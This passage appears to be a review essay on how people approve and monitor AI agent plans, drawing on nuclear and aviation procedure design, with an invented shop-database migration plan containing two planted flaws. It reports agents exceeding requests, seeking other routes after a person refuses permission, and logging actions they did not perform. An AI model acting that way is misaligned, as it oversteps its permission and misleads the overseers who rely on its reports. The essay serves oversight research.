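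In a second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt instead roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with no prompt. This analysis also made the tasks with errors look easier to judge, although their raw scores were lower. One possible explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak support for either prompt.

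### What approvers could borrow from procedures

The two-column format suggests giving each step of an AI plan an expected result and a contingency. Crews use these to notice that an action has failed. An approver could treat them as predictions and check them against their own knowledge of the system. This assumes that people can judge an effect more easily than a command. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives some support for this assumption. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved a request that showed a command without its effect on the files.

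The strongest objection is that the same model writes the step and the prediction. If it has misinterpreted the request, its predictions will fit the misinterpretation, and a full table may look as though someone has checked it. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present. Approvers would also have to read every contingency, whereas a crew normally reads the contingencies in the right-hand column only when something goes wrong. Still, the monitor can later check a definite prediction against what happened, even if the prediction doesn't help the approver.

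A plan should also state each condition next to its purpose. When a flowchart separated the two conditions for restarting the coolant pumps, a crew could act on an answer that was no longer true. Similarly, an approver cannot judge whether a condition is sufficient without knowing what it protects. "Check that nobody is placing an order" sounds adequate on its own, but if the plan adds that orders must not arrive during copying, the approver has a reason to ask what happens after the check.

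This assumes that the stated purpose is informative, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any step. The software that runs an agent's actions and asks people for permission is called a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the harness's own warning before the model's description, because a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. A purpose that the approver can check against the system is more useful than one that only offers reassurance that the step is safe.

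Entry and stop conditions in an AI plan would show when an approval applies. In aviation, where procedures lacked these conditions, one flight crew used an in-flight hydraulic checklist while taxiing, and another repeated a landing-gear procedure six times. Approval of an AI plan presumably also depends on circumstances, which may have changed by the time the agent acts. A plan could state that it applies only while a backup exists and that the agent must stop after two failed attempts.

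Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a need for such limits. Their agents sometimes did more than asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given. Agents also look for another route after a person refuses permission, which can feel like overreach if the person objected to the whole action. But nobody can list every change that should stop the work, just as event-based procedures could not list every accident. Very broad stop conditions would interrupt the agent so often that people might stop reading them. The harness also has to enforce the limits, since an agent may misjudge its own stop conditions.

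A trial run is the closest counterpart to validation. He and colleagues suggest letting an agent complete a simulated round first, so people can examine the plan and its outcome together. This works only if the trial resembles the real task closely enough to expose the same faults. A trial on a copy of a database can do so, but a payment or an email to a customer is harder to simulate.

The effort of a trial is also harder to justify for an AI plan. A nuclear plant can use a validated procedure for years, while an approver may need a new trial for every plan. A successful trial also doesn't guarantee that the agent will take the same actions next time. The credit-card plan succeeded in 78 per cent of unsupervised runs, and a plan with that success rate would pass three trials in a row 47 per cent of the time. Replaying the recorded actions would remove this variation, but only if the real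 system had not changed since the trial.

### One plan in three layouts

The following example is an invented illustration. An online shop wants to move its orders from an old database to a new one, and an agent proposes seven steps. The plan contains two planted flaws. As prose, it reads:

> Check that no customer is placing an order, then back up the old database and count its orders. Create the order tables in the new database and copy the counted orders into them, which should take about two hours. Confirm that the new database holds the same number of orders. Connect the shop to the new database and delete the old one. Place a test order, and if it fails, reconnect the shop to the old database.

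The two-column version separates the steps and adds what the prose left out:

| Action and expected result | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| 1. Check for customers placing an order. Expected: none. | Wait until there are none. |
| 2. Back up the old database and count its orders. Expected: a complete backup and 10,000 orders. | Stop and report the fault. |
| 3. Create the order tables in the new database. Expected: empty tables. | Remove the tables and create them again. |
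| 4. Copy the counted orders. Expected: copying ends within about two hours. | Empty the new tables and repeat step 4. |
| 5. Count the orders in the new database. Expected: 10,000. | Empty the new tables and go back to step 4. |
| 6. Connect the shop to the new database and delete the old one. Expected: the shop is connected and the old database is gone. | Stop and report the fault. |
| 7. Place a test order. Expected: it appears in the new database. | Reconnect the shop to the old database. |

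The flowchart has an eighth box because the last contingency needs its own place:

| Box | Contents | Where the lines lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any customer placing an order? | Yes: box 1. No: box 2. |
| 2 | Back up the old database and count its orders. | Box 3 |
| 3 | Create the order tables in the new database. | Box 4 |
| 4 | Copy the counted orders. | Box 5 |
| 5 | Does the new database hold the number counted in box 2? | Yes: box 6. No: empty the tables and return to box 4. |
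| 6 | Connect the shop to the new database and delete the old one. | Box 7 |
| 7 | Does a test order work? | Yes: end. No: box 8. |
| 8 | Reconnect the shop to the old database. | End |

One flaw is that step 6 deletes the database that step 7 needs if the test fails. In the prose version, the word "finally" makes the test sound like a sensible precaution. In the two-column version, the contradiction is between the left column of row 6 and the right column of row 7, so an approver who reads only the left column will miss it. In the flowchart, the only route to box 8 passes through the deletion, which should help a reader who traces the route backwards notice the flaw.

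The other flaw is that the first check goes out of date. The shop stays open during the copying, and if it receives 30 orders an hour, about 60 will reach only the old database, which step 6 then deletes. The count in step 5 will not reveal the missing orders, because it compares the new database with a number from before the copying began. The two-column layout may make this flaw harder to see, since "Expected: 10,000" looks like a careful check. The flowchart has the same outdated comparison.

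A better plan would have the agent close the shop to new orders before the backup and keep it closed until the test order has worked. The agent would count the orders in both databases after copying, and keep the old database until someone separately approved deleting it. Closing the shop would lose two hours of sales, so this plan makes visible a business decision that was hidden in the first one. The owner might prefer to keep the shop open and have the agent copy the late orders separately.

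A trial run might not reveal either flaw. On a test copy with no customers, no orders would arrive during the copying. The test order would probably succeed, so nobody would need the deleted database. To reveal both flaws, the approver would have to ask for a trial in which orders arrive during the copying and the test order fails.

### Approving a whole plan or each action

Some harnesses ask for permission before every action, which can mean hundreds of requests in a session. Many users turn the requests off, as had happened in 80 of the 290 file reports. Those who keep answering may not be reading carefully. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working, rather than growing trust.

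Approving a whole plan at once replaces many decisions with one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats this as a way to reduce fatigue, and notes that plans give approvers more information than the single-line commands in most current requests. But approval then depends on a single reading of the plan, a task that participants in the study by He and colleagues did poorly.

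Designers can combine the two methods. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar et al., 2025) describes an interface in which users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and must approve actions that cannot be undone. The automated checklist from Delft likewise left irreversible switches to the pilot. In the migration, the approver could approve the whole plan and still receive a separate request before the deletion. That request would need to show that the deletion was permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission requests show whether a person can recover from an action.

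### What monitors need to see

Monitors may not watch an agent while it works. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described supervising software agents by setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar that found developers did little live monitoring and relied more on later review. Several participants who used Magentic-UI also wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

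Marking the agent's current step in the plan would help people who return to it after an interruption. Crews mark their place in a procedure to avoid omitting steps. Monitors would use the mark to see what has changed and what the agent will do next, but the idea carries over because they also have to recover from interruptions. A display could mark finished, current and remaining steps, as COPMA-II did with colours.

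However, an agent's actions don't always correspond to the steps of its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports a test in which two people examined 100 runs and judged whether the agent had kept to the structure of its plan. They agreed on 71 runs. Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.35. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 55 runs by chance alone. A marker may therefore move from step 3 to step 4 even when it is unclear whether step 3 happened as planned. The display should show actions that it cannot match to any step, instead of assigning them to the nearest one.

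Monitors also need help keeping track of continuing conditions. Control-room crews can forget a continuing step, and a person supervising several agents is at least as likely to forget one. In the migration, the continuing condition is that the shop accepts no orders. Software can check this for the monitor and raise an alarm or stop the copying if an order arrives.

The main objection is that an alarm covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. The agent that proposed checking once for open orders might not propose checking continuously. If approvers add many conditions, the monitor may face so many alarms that the important one is hard to pick out. A few conditions tied to irreversible harm, such as the loss of an order, would be easier to watch.

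The display should also judge whether a step is complete from the actual state of the system, not from the agent's report. An agent's log can mislead a monitor much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. One Magentic-UI user asked for food from a restaurant's website, and the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The user believed the log, but the browser showed only two. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common agent error in its preliminary study was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the action it performed.

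This suggestion carries over well because harness software can often inspect a cart, a file or a database without asking the agent. As with sensed checklist items, though, a correct indication can make people stop looking. A state display can confirm that an action has happened, but not that it was the right action. The count of 10,000 orders in the migration comes from the real database, but the plan compares it with the wrong number.

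People also miss faults when they are paying attention. *When Should Users Check?* describes participants who overlooked an agent's mistake because they expected it to correct itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks. Some outputs were correct, some failed visibly, and others contained silent defects, faults that produce no obvious error. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A monitor therefore needs a test suited to the likely fault. For the migration, the test would be to search for orders placed after the copying began.

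Checking each action helped with one of He and colleagues' six tasks. When people could check and change the agent's choice of itinerary, 23 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 6 per cent without supervision. But average success across all six tasks hardly changed.

### Comparisons of layout

None of these studies compared different layouts of the same AI plan, shown to approvers before the agent carried it out. He et al. used numbered lists throughout, and Ghosh et al. varied the questions about a plan but not its layout. The closest experiments concern finished work or written reasoning.

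Wu and colleagues tested a graph of an agent's completed run. Twenty people reviewed runs through a chat interface, with or without the graph. Their judgments of whether the agent had completed the task were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

| Fault in the run | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
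| Two groups of articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One group of books had no sheet of its own | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent did not filter out old customer reviews | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the fault changed its visible structure. A missing branch was easy to see, but most people overlooked the subtler missing connection in the last task. Looking at the graph alone was not enough, and people succeeded most often when they also compared it with the output or the original request. People saw the graph in addition to the chat, so the experiment shows the value of extra information, not of one layout over another. Every run contained a fault, so a person who rejected everything would have scored full marks. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the graph made people better at finding faults or just more suspicious.

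A flowchart did less well in the second of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies. Twelve people used three kinds of summary to judge an agent's answers from finished runs, and they could also consult the full record. They identified wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart, 52 per cent with text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

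This matters for flowcharts because a sequence of boxes can look sensible even when one contains a bad result. But each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the errors were to find. With only 23 judgements of wrong answers for each summary, the difference between 39 and 65 per cent would not be statistically significant even if every judgement were independent. A third study, also with 12 people, tested a new interface based on the earlier findings. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

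Diagrams have worked better for checking written reasoning. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked a model's reasoning more accurately with interactive formats than with ordinary text. A graph of connected steps was best for finding which step was wrong. The interactive formats also had features such as playback controls, so the layout may not explain the whole improvement. Also, unlike the shop's list of orders, a chain of reasoning doesn't change while a person reads it.

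Long records of finished runs are especially hard to search as text. In a small test described in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people used a command-line viewer to find features such as repeated commands in an agent's records, and gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts. The test involved searching many records, which is a different task from judging one short plan.

The layout of a plan may also affect the agent that carries it out. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares sequential plans, checklists, pseudocode (instructions written like a computer program) and narrative plans when AI models act on them. The ranking varied between models, and the uncertainty ranges were wide. The best layout for the approver may therefore not be the best for the agent. The harness could give the approver and the agent different versions, but someone would then have to make sure that both versions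 described the same actions.

Comparing layouts directly with approvers would be much easier than running a trial with nuclear crews. If approvers found 40 per cent of planted flaws in one layout and 60 per cent in another, researchers would need about 100 independent judgements of flawed plans in each layout to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to include correct plans, to count false alarms. They would need to plant several kinds of flaw, because the migration example suggests that the best layout for finding a contradiction between steps could differ from the best layout for finding a check that goes out of date.
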